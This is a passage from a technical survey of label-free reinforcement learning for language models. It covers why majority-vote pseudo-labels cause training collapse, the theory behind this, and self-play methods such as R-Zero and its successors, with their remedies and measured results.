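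The third remedy is to train on the easiest third of DAPO. It worked whether the researchers chose the problems by the starting model's accuracy, which requires gold answers, or by the vote share of its majority answer, which doesn't. The model became about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset with gold answers, and it didn't collapse in three passes, which took as many steps as one pass over the full set. Ordinary SRT had failed well before that point. The reward quickly approached 1 and settled at around 0.9, which left the model with little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this prevented the collapse, and note that longer training might still cause one.

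### Why voting sharpens the model

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether better settings could prevent collapse altogether. Their team includes several of TTRL's developers.

Their theory starts with a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled solution ends in the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training could fully optimize the majority-vote reward under this penalty, it would multiply the probability of every solution with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescale. The new probability of the majority answer would be

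$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether the answer is right or wrong.

These values are upper bounds, since a real update takes one gradient step and covers only part of the distance to $p'$. He and colleagues measured the actual increase on four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 samples each. On one problem, $p$ rose from 13% at step 1 to 39% at step 10, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50.

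They then prove a convergence theorem under two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$.

Under these assumptions, $p$ converges to 1. The remaining gap shrinks geometrically, by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update at the fastest. If $\hat a_0$ is the initial majority answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, the final model is

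$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}(y\text{ ends in }\hat a_0)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}(y'\text{ ends in }\hat a_0)}.$$

This is the starting model with all other answers removed. ReST-EM's E-step uses the same formula but keeps the solutions with the gold answer. In this idealized setting, majority-vote training is therefore rejection sampling that uses the starting model's majority answer in place of the gold answer.

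The theorem depends mainly on the first assumption. That assumption held on the four test problems, but a vote over the 1,024 samples used there is much less likely to change by chance than a vote over the usual 8. The theorem also treats each problem in isolation, whereas Wilson and colleagues found that training on other problems corrected some wrong majority answers.

The theorem predicts the direction of training better than its speed. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default experiments. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $p'$ approaches 1, so the formula puts no useful limit on how fast the model can sharpen.

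### How long the gains last

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with GRPO, using 8 samples per problem and 64 problems per step. One pass through the dataset took about 270 steps. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with gold answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, test accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Nearly every setting tried for the temperature, the number of samples, the penalty and the size of each update eventually led to a decline. A model trained with the most stable choices combined still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

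Training collapsed sooner with more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for the whole pass with 8 or fewer. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but according to He and colleagues, it also reinforces that answer more strongly.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made the model collapse sooner, within 20 steps. However, those 20 steps contain up to 1,280 updates, so the collapse may have taken at least as many updates as in the most stable run.

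Other label-free rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, since repeated tokens are easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to deteriorate.

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing preferences by training the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. On 22 of them, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward was the model's average log-probability for its own tokens, not a vote, so the results support the theorem about voting only indirectly.

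Training could still help on other problems. The team trained a separate model on each of six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and tested each model on two others. The answers to both changed from wrong to right. But both had also improved in the first test, so the model already leaned towards the right answers.

### Small training sets are more stable

He and colleagues also trained on random subsets of DAPO. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model attempted 19,200 problems, counting repeats.

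| Different problems | Passes in 600 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

When the three smallest runs were repeated with three random seeds, training on 32 problems never collapsed, while training on 512 always did. Extra problems had sometimes made little difference when training used gold answers, but they did harm with majority voting.

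With 32 problems, the model's sampled answers soon agreed on nearly every problem, and its accuracy on those problems stayed high. He and colleagues think it memorized answers to them without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which supports this explanation to some extent. But the difference is modest, and they measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, not on a common set.

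The limit of somewhere between 128 and 512 problems probably doesn't apply to every model and dataset. SRT trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, or about 570 steps, without a clear collapse. Sets of 32 or 128 problems might also fail after more than 600 steps.

Comparing full datasets is less informative. In one pass over each dataset, the model showed clear signs of collapse on the sets of 40,000 and 56,000 problems but not on those of 8,000 and 17,000. At 64 problems per step, the two larger sets take roughly 600 and 900 steps and the smaller ones 125 and 270, so the longer training could explain the whole difference.

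In the most extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Only one or two votes were correct at a few early steps, and none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, and the model didn't collapse. This is good evidence that training on a small set is stable, but the model is very unlikely to have learned mathematics from those labels. The gains probably have the same causes as those from random rewards.

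Training on small sets is stable, which also helps explain why TTRL could train on 30 AIME problems for 80 passes. In a similar test, He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without a collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. But there is less to gain once the model's sampled answers agree on every problem. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on test sets, majority-vote accuracy rose only a little above the starting model's, with larger gains on larger sets.

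### Which models last longest

How long majority-vote training keeps working depends heavily on the starting model. He et al. tracked the share of vote-based rewards that matched the rewards gold answers would have given. This share fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

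The larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suggest that larger models fit the errors in the votes more quickly.

They propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with gold answers. For this purpose, they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Among seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more from gold answers. With settings chosen to speed it up, collapse took 14 to 195 steps, and testing all seven models used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with gold answers.

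He et al. say that this test needs no gold answers, but their definition of collapse depends on knowing which rewards are correct. Someone without gold answers would have to look for another sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat et al. observed.

### Which answer a question settles on

The convergence theorem assumes that whichever answer starts ahead stays ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park et al., 2026) studied what happens when two answers start nearly tied.

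Suppose the model gives answer A slightly more probability than answer B. In a vote of eight samples, B will often win by chance. Training on the winning answer makes it more likely to win the next vote. After a few votes, one answer is far enough ahead that the other rarely wins, and further training widens the lead.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the starting probabilities and $g=\log(p_A/p_B)$ the initial gap. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own parameter, the probability that B overtakes A is approximately

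$$P(\text{B wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma$ measures the total noise from voting with small samples. If the answers start level, each wins half the time. B wins 16% of the time if A's initial lead is $\sigma\sqrt\eta$, and about 2% of the time if the lead is twice that. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, because the noise in the votes averages out before the model has moved far.

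Hwang and colleagues tested this on ten-option multiple-choice questions, using two Qwen models and a Llama model. They counted a question as settled when one option reached 95% probability. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the answer never changed on any of the 1,792 settled questions in those sets. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading option was wrong and the second one right on 113 of the 500 questions, so which option wins affects accuracy.

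The simple formula predicted real training badly, because the options share parameters in a neural network. Lowering the probability of an unpopular option also moves the two leaders, and it may pull one down more than the other. This adds a shift $b$ to the gap:

$$P(\text{B wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g+b}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

If $b$ is negative and large enough, B becomes the most likely winner even though it starts behind. Hwang and colleagues can calculate $b$ before training by measuring how strongly a change to one option affects the others. They also used these measurements to simulate the full race in advance, which predicted the winners better than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes.

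Questions trained together also affect one another. When 64 questions shared a training run, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when questions were trained separately. Training on questions that settle early keeps pushing the other questions towards the answers that won on the early ones.

These experiments were much simpler than training on math problems because the model chose a single letter without writing any reasoning, and the training used no clipping or penalty. It is not known whether the formula holds for long solutions, although the same feedback between votes and probabilities exists there.

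### Why wrong votes can cancel early and cause collapse later

Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes mostly cancel within a batch. This seems to conflict with the collapse that the other two teams observed, but the runs were very different.

| Run | Problems per step | Steps | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 256 | 26 | Less than one | Large gains |
| SRT on DAPO | 16 | 400–600 to the peak | Less than one | Collapse after the peak |
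| He and colleagues, most stable settings | 64 | About 1,000 | About four | Collapse |
| He and colleagues, 32 problems | 32 | 600 | 600 | Stable |

The most obvious difference is how long the models were trained. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps. At that point in training, SRT and the main runs by He and colleagues were still improving about as fast as with gold answers, and all three sets of results agree on this early period.

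Batch size probably matters too. SRT used 16 problems per step, well below the minimum of 37 to 66 that Wilson and colleagues estimated, so each update should have been much noisier.

The rest of the explanation is inference, since no one has measured the gradients all the way to a collapse. A steady buildup of small errors at the measured rate doesn't explain a collapse, because the gold gradients would add up faster. Wilson and colleagues measured cosines between steps of 0.03 for the errors and 0.40 for the gold gradients. If these stayed constant and every step had the same length, the errors over 600 steps would add up to about four times the length of a random walk. But if the errors and gold gradients were equally long at each step, the total error would fall from 40% of the total gold gradient after 26 steps to 28% after 600.

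One likely change during training is that the useful signal runs out. Easy problems soon reach unanimous votes, which produce no gradient. The remaining updates come from problems with split votes, where the majority is more often wrong. This would explain why training on the easiest third of DAPO lasted longer.

The errors may also become more alike. Early wrong answers differ from problem to problem. But if the model begins to favour one answer everywhere, as it did under SRT, every problem where that answer wins the vote reinforces the preference. Such errors add up across a batch, as they did when Wilson and colleagues deliberately rewarded short solutions. Hwang and colleagues found that settled questions influence unsettled ones, which suggests how such a preference could spread.

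The small-set experiments suggest that repeating problems makes training safer, although Wilson and colleagues expected it to be dangerous. Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues both suggest reasons. With 32 problems, the model can settle on a separate answer to each one, after which training has almost no effect. With thousands, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its votes are split, and giving the same answer to every problem may be the easiest way to make the votes agree. Repeating a few problems would then preserve the model's wrong answers to them but protect the rest of the model.

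### Ignoring weak majorities

Several methods try to make the vote itself more reliable. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, start from a flaw in using GRPO with votes. If a fraction $f$ of the samples gives the majority answer, each of those samples has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Training pushes the model harder towards the winning answer when that answer has a smaller share of the votes. In the earlier example, the advantage is 0.77 for the winning answer to problem A but 1.73 for an answer that wins on problem C with only two votes, even though the answer to C is much less trustworthy.

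Their method, SCRL, treats the majority answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, it gives no answer a positive label. It also penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from solutions with above-average uncertainty. The uncertainty condition is meant to spare rare answers that might be correct. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per problem.

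| Benchmark | Before training | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| AMC | 34.0% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MATH-500 | 46.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| Minerva | 10.1% | 14.5% (peak) | 41.6% |
| GPQA | 23.0% | 25.5% | 25.4% |

SCRL's average was 7.7 points higher than TTRL's, but most of that came from Minerva, where TTRL got much worse after its peak. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL led by an average of 2.8 points, and nearly all of that came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL led by 1.6 points overall but did worse than TTRL on Minerva.

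Abstaining helps with problem C, where SCRL would give no positive label, but not with problem B, where the wrong majority easily passes both tests.

### Looking for agreement elsewhere

Another approach is to ask the same question in different words. In Co-Reward, the majority answer to one version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. This should remove mistakes caused by a particular wording, but a model with a real misconception will probably make the same mistake in both versions. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *JURY-RL* that agreement across rephrasings often makes training more stable but usually only delays the collapse.

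*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a method that looks for agreement within each solution. At every intermediate step, CoVo checks which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. In correct solutions, this tends to be the solution's own final answer from an early step onward, while in wrong solutions it changes more often. CoVo rewards early and steady agreement with the solution's final answer, and adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning.

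Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH-500 after training with CoVo and 51.8% after GRPO with gold answers. However, a model that gave every question the same answer, and settled on it from the first line, would also look perfectly consistent. CoVo's bonus for unpredictable reasoning may discourage this, but its reward still contains no independent evidence about which answer is correct.

### JURY-RL: checking the winning answer with a proof

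JURY-RL adds that evidence by having a separate system try to prove the answer that wins the model's vote. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Because JURY-RL checks only the winning answer, it needs only one verification per problem at each training step.

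A failed proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong. The system may have translated the problem badly or failed to find a proof that exists. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would produce no gradient, and rewarding the majority would bring back the original problem. Chen and colleagues instead penalize the majority answer and favour the more popular of the remaining ones. If $\alpha$ is the majority's vote share and $c$ a positive constant, the reward is

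$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\,\alpha+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if solution } i \text{ has the majority answer,}\\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z)+c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the other minority solutions that agree with solution $i$, and $\bar z$ is its average over the minority solutions. The rewards for each problem add up to zero.

If the translation is accurate, a sound check can't confirm the wrong majority answer on problem B. The five solutions with that answer each get $-0.23c$, the two correct solutions each get $0.10+0.39c$, and the remaining wrong one gets $-0.21+0.39c$. The correct solutions therefore get the highest reward, which no method based only on the majority vote can achieve here.

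The same rule does harm on problem A if the system fails to prove the correct answer. The votes split the same way, so the five correct solutions receive the penalty and the two that agree on a wrong answer receive the highest reward. JURY-RL therefore depends on how often the system can prove correct answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. It was more accurate on mathematics than the other label-free methods, including majority voting and Co-Reward. Its pass@1 was comparable to training with gold answers, and its pass@k was higher.

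## R-Zero: a model that writes its own problems and votes on the answers

Majority-vote training needs no gold answers, but it still needs questions. ScPO reduced this need by having a model write extra questions from a few examples. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started from a pretrained model and a prompt asking for competition problems, with no example questions.

R-Zero writes its own problems, so it never runs out of new ones, but its accuracy still peaks within about three iterations. This suggests that a shortage of problems is not what limits majority-vote training.

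### The Challenger and the Solver

R-Zero makes two copies of the model. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers them. One iteration has four steps:

1. Train the Challenger with GRPO for 5 steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question 10 times, and the Challenger's reward depends on how far the answers agree.
2. Have the updated Challenger write 8,000 questions. The Solver again answers each one 10 times, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
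3. Keep the questions on which the majority answer has 3 to 7 of the 10 votes.
4. Train the Solver on these questions with GRPO for 15 steps, rewarding answers that match the pseudo-label.

Let $v$ be the vote share of the majority answer. The Challenger's reward for difficulty is

$$r_{\text{unc}}=1-2\,\big|v-\tfrac12\big|,$$

which is highest when the Solver is half sure of its answer. To discourage near-copies, R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. A question in a group of $|C|$ questions, from a batch of $B$, gets the total reward

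$$r=\max\!\Big(0,\;r_{\text{unc}}-\frac{|C|}{B}\Big).$$

Here is how three invented questions might fare:

| Question | Votes for the majority answer | Difficulty reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers? | 9 of 10 | 0.2 | Discarded as too easy |
| In how many ways can five people sit round a table if two of them must not be neighbours? | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | Kept |
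| How many closed knight's tours does a 6 × 6 chessboard have? | 2 of 10 | 0.4 | Discarded as too hard |

If the seating question were one of 32 similar questions in a batch of 128, a penalty of 0.25 would lower its reward to 0.55. A question unlike any other in the batch loses less than 0.01.

The correct answer to the seating question is 12. If six of the Solver's answers were 24 instead, the reward would still be 0.8, and the Solver would train on 24.

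### Gains by model size and iteration

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 base models of four sizes.

| Parameters | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
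| 8 billion | 48.6% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% | – |

Most of the gain came in the first iteration, and the larger models improved for longer. After three iterations, two Llama-based models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had gained only 2.7 and 2.1 points.

The 4B model peaked after 45 Solver steps, or about 5,800 questions at 128 per step. SRT peaked on the fixed DAPO set after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and settings differ too much for a close comparison, but an endless supply of questions didn't postpone the decline.

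Training the Challenger mattered most on the 4B model, where R-Zero scored 4.9 points higher than a version with an untrained Challenger. On the 8B model and the two Llama-based models, the difference was only 1.5 to 1.8 points. Selecting questions carefully may work as well as training a model to write them. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps the problem writer frozen, has it produce and mutate questions, and selects among them using the Solver's scores. This method was competitive with R-Zero in less than half the training time.

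Training on 12,000 MATH problems with gold answers brought the 4B model to 49.0% and the 8B model to 53.2%, about the same as R-Zero. Training with R-Zero first and then with gold answers raised the scores to as high as 51.3% and 56.8%.

The size of the gains is less certain because it depends on how one measures the starting model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero on the same 4B model. They measured 46.2% before training and 49.1% at the peak, a gain of 2.9 points compared with the original 6.5. Just over half of the difference between the two papers' starting scores came from one benchmark, Minerva. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the R-Zero paper itself lists this model's starting score as 50.6% in one table and 37.4% in another, though both tables list 55.5% after training.

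### Harder problems, less reliable labels

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The questions got harder, as the Solver from the first iteration answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. But pseudo-label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, it was 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four iterations.

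The half-sure reward makes this hard to avoid. GRPO learns only from questions with mixed results, and the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is greatest when half the solutions earn it. Huang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that makes the same point. If $p$ is the chance that the Solver is right, its distance from the best possible Solver is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}\ge\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

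where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty on changing the model. The bound is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, so a question that the Solver gets right half the time has the most to teach. But without a gold answer, R-Zero can't measure $p$ and uses the vote share instead.

A vote in which only about half the answers agree is also among the least reliable. Suppose the Solver gives the correct answer 50% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. In a vote of 10, the wrong answer wins outright about 30% of the time. If the split were 80% to 10%, it would almost never win. R-Zero discards any question on which 8 or more of the 10 votes agree, although those questions have the most trustworthy labels. ScPO gives such questions more weight, and training on the easiest third of DAPO kept SRT from collapsing.

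Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline, though. Label accuracy, as judged by Gemini, was nearly the same at every model size in a given iteration, yet the 0.6B model started to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also makes a model less varied or amplifies its biases.

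Using separate models to write and solve the questions helps. When a single 4B model did both, accuracy peaked after one iteration, and only 33% of the pseudo-labels were correct by the third. The team thinks a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### The same problems in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that the penalty fell over time while actual repetition rose. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can come back as one about cars and motorcycles, with wheels instead of legs. GPT-4o judged that 71% of new questions repeated an earlier one at first, and 84% later. It was instructed to count any question that used the same technique as a duplicate, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the increase is more informative than the percentages.

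Li, Huang and colleagues sorted questions by their mathematical structure and found the same trend. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in the first iteration and 69% in the fifth. Grouping by BLEU had split the most common type into 22 groups, which nearly cancels the penalty. If a type fills 30% of a batch, each of its questions should lose 0.3, but splitting the type into 22 equal groups reduces that to about 0.014.

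R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into a vector. Similar programs get similar vectors, even if the questions describe different situations. R-Diverse also stores the vectors of earlier questions that passed the vote filter, and penalizes a new question if its vector is too close to any one of them or, on average, to all of them. About 30% of the Solver's training questions come from earlier iterations, to preserve its earlier skills.

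*Questioning the Questions* proposes a simpler remedy, R-Quest. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with 8 others from the same batch, and the Challenger gets no difficulty reward if any of them is the same type. If a fraction $p$ of the batch is of one type, a question of that type passes with a probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p = 0.1$ and 6% when $p = 0.3$. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but also lowered accuracy, perhaps because it blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

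### Questions without answers

Many of R-Zero's questions have no correct answer. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, check 200 questions from each iteration. In the first iteration, 76.5% were valid. By the fifth, only 39.5% were, and the rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions.

Some faults in questions are easy to overlook. Li, He and colleagues show how difficulty rises from one iteration to the next with a series of number theory questions. The first asks for the smallest $n$ such that $n^2$ has twice as many divisors as $n$. No such number exists, because a perfect square has an odd number of divisors. The last defines $n$ as "super-divisible" if dividing $\phi(n)$, a standard function of $n$, by each divisor of $n$ leaves a prime remainder. No number is super-divisible, because 1 is a divisor of every number and dividing by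 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime. The Solver can still vote on such questions, and R-Zero rewards it for agreeing with the most common answer.

In the fifth iteration, the vote filter lowered the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 27.6%. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove faulty questions, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. The likely reason for the drop is that the filter also removes questions with high agreement, most of which are probably sound, while faulty questions can easily get mid-range agreement and pass.

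To test whether faulty questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The versions shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were faulty in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model reached 49.9% with the repaired questions and 46.5% with the faulty ones, barely above its starting score.

Before self-play begins, R-Quest therefore teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol labels a set of R-Zero questions as valid or invalid and supplies answers to the valid ones. The Solver trains on this set, with a penalty for rejecting a valid question. During self-play, it responds to each new question nine times. If the fraction $u$ of responses that reject the question exceeds one half, the Challenger gets a negative reward of $\tfrac12-u$. A tenth of the Solver's later training data comes from the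 labelled set.

From the fourth iteration on, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions were valid. In the tenth iteration, the majority-vote label was correct for 54.7% of R-Quest's valid questions, compared with 2.1% of R-Zero's.

### Near-ties and recurring mistakes

Even a valid question gives a poor label if two answers are nearly tied. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked the pseudo-labels from R-Zero-style training against human-verified answers and found that accuracy fell from 83% to 65% over five iterations. Their system, DiagEvo, keeps a question only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next one. With 12 votes, a lead of six to three is enough, but six to four is not. This rule added 1.4 points on mathematics. Neither it nor SCRL's similar rule can help with problem B.

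DiagEvo also tries to choose more useful questions. Wei and colleagues point out that a question can be suitably difficult without covering anything the Solver needs to practise. A separate model compares a solution that matched the pseudo-label with one that didn't, and records why they differ. In one case, two solutions to a logarithm equation both reached $x=3\pm2\sqrt3$, but only one checked the requirement that $x$ be greater than 5. The system stored "missing domain checks" as a weakness, and the Challenger wrote new questions that required them.

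DiagEvo stops targeting a weakness once the Solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average. A weakness would therefore count as mastered even if the Solver made the same mistake every time. Still, storing weaknesses raised pseudo-label accuracy in the fifth iteration from 65% to 72%, and adding the vote rule raised it to 75%.

### When a new iteration contains nothing new

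Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for a single measure of whether another iteration is worthwhile. They fine-tune a small language model on the questions and solutions from iteration $t-1$, then measure how well it predicts the text from iteration $t$. If $\bar\ell(\mathcal D)$ is its average loss per token on a dataset, the "learnable information gain" is

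$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1}).$$

A value near zero means that the new text is no harder to predict than the old. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, this equals

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D_t\,\|\,\mathcal D_{t-1})+H(\mathcal D_t)-H(\mathcal D_{t-1}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. So $C_t$ can also reach zero when the new data do differ from the old, if they have become less varied by the same amount. That is still a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that the two datasets have the same content.

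In a 15-iteration run on Qwen3-4B, $C_t$ reached zero in the third iteration. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth and fell to 28.9% by the fifteenth. Pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell by nearly half. This run used MATH problems and checked solutions against gold answers, so it was not a pure test of R-Zero, but it suggests that a model can get worse during self-training even without wrong pseudo-labels.

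The remedy, ATRI, gives more weight to text to which the small model assigns low probability, and stops training when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first value for two iterations. With neither part, the 4B model scored 50.2%. The weighting alone raised its score to 51.3%, the stopping rule alone to 52.5%, and both together to 53.6%.

The stopping rule may be the more useful part, because ScPO and SRT both needed some gold answers to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues applied it to six methods, including STaR, SPIN and R-Zero. It raised the methods' average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the average for the checkpoints that scored best on the test set.

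### How many more iterations the remedies bought

Most of ATRI's benefit comes from stopping self-play in time, so it doesn't extend self-play. The other three remedies, R-Diverse, R-Quest and DiagEvo, moved the peak. R-Diverse and R-Quest are compared with R-Zero, and DiagEvo with a version that has the same vote rule but no stored weaknesses. DiagEvo's scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the others are averages over seven.

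| Remedy | Model | Peak of the baseline | Peak with the remedy | Iterations run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-4B | 49.1%, iteration 3 | 52.6%, iteration 5 | 5 |
| R-Quest | Qwen3-4B | 49.1%, iteration 3 | 51.9%, iteration 10 | 10 |
| DiagEvo | Qwen3-8B | 69.5%, iteration 3 | 72.3%, iteration 5 | 7 |

R-Diverse was still improving when its run ended, so it delayed the decline by at least two iterations. But when Wang and colleagues ran it for 15 iterations, it eventually declined like the other methods. The size of its lead over R-Zero is also uncertain. Li, He and colleagues report 3.5 points on the 4B model, while Li, Huang and colleagues found only 0.7 over five iterations.

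DiagEvo also peaked two iterations later than the baseline, then fell to 71.4% by the seventh iteration. The delay came from storing weaknesses, since the baseline also used the vote rule.

R-Quest remained stable the longest, reaching its best score at the tenth iteration, when R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%, well below the untrained model. Removing R-Quest's validity check made accuracy collapse in the later iterations, while removing its repetition check caused only a mild decline. But R-Quest had already reached 51.6% by the fifth iteration, and the next five added only 0.3 points. These results show that self-play can remain stable for longer, but not that it keeps producing large gains.

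### How accurate is "zero data"?

R-Zero's training set contains no outside questions or answers, but the model had already learned a great deal from human text. Before any self-play, Qwen3-4B solved 88% of GSM8K and 68% of MATH-500, and it could write competition-style problems when asked. Huang told VentureBeat that R-Zero is a path to AI that is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data", which is true only of the training set.

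Instruction tuning plays a smaller part, because R-Zero starts from base models. But these models can already follow a prompt that asks for private planning, fixed tags and a boxed answer, so their pretraining data presumably included something similar. Pretraining also matters for the Llama models. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning gave poor results on the original Llama, so Huang and colleagues used versions that had been trained further.

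The methods that lasted longer than R-Zero all used other models. R-Diverse uses a coding model and an encoder, and DiagEvo uses an instruction-tuned model to diagnose mistakes. R-Quest needs no outside model during self-play, but its Solver first learns from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels and answers. Some papers use "zero data" even more loosely. *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver, describes its method as learning from zero data, although it uses predefined preference pairs.

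Wang and colleagues argue that a truly closed loop can't add information. Let $X$ be the ability the model is trying to acquire and $P_t$ its parameters at iteration $t$. If the new training data depend only on $P_t$ and random noise, then by a standard theorem called the data processing inequality,

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

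This limit is weaker than it sounds, because mutual information doesn't account for the work needed to use what one knows. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules doesn't make someone a good player. Similarly, a model can get better at reasoning by practising with knowledge it already has, which is consistent with R-Zero's early gains. The inequality does rule out learning something that was missing from the start, such as a date that never appeared in the pretraining data. It no longer applies if something outside the model checks the answers.

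## Self-written problems checked by a program or proof checker

R-Zero's labels became less reliable as its questions got harder, because the model's agreement with itself was the only evidence for an answer. A model can instead write problems whose solutions an external program, such as a code interpreter or Lean, can check. This gives each problem something close to a gold answer, using computer time instead of human work.

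### Absolute Zero: programs as problems

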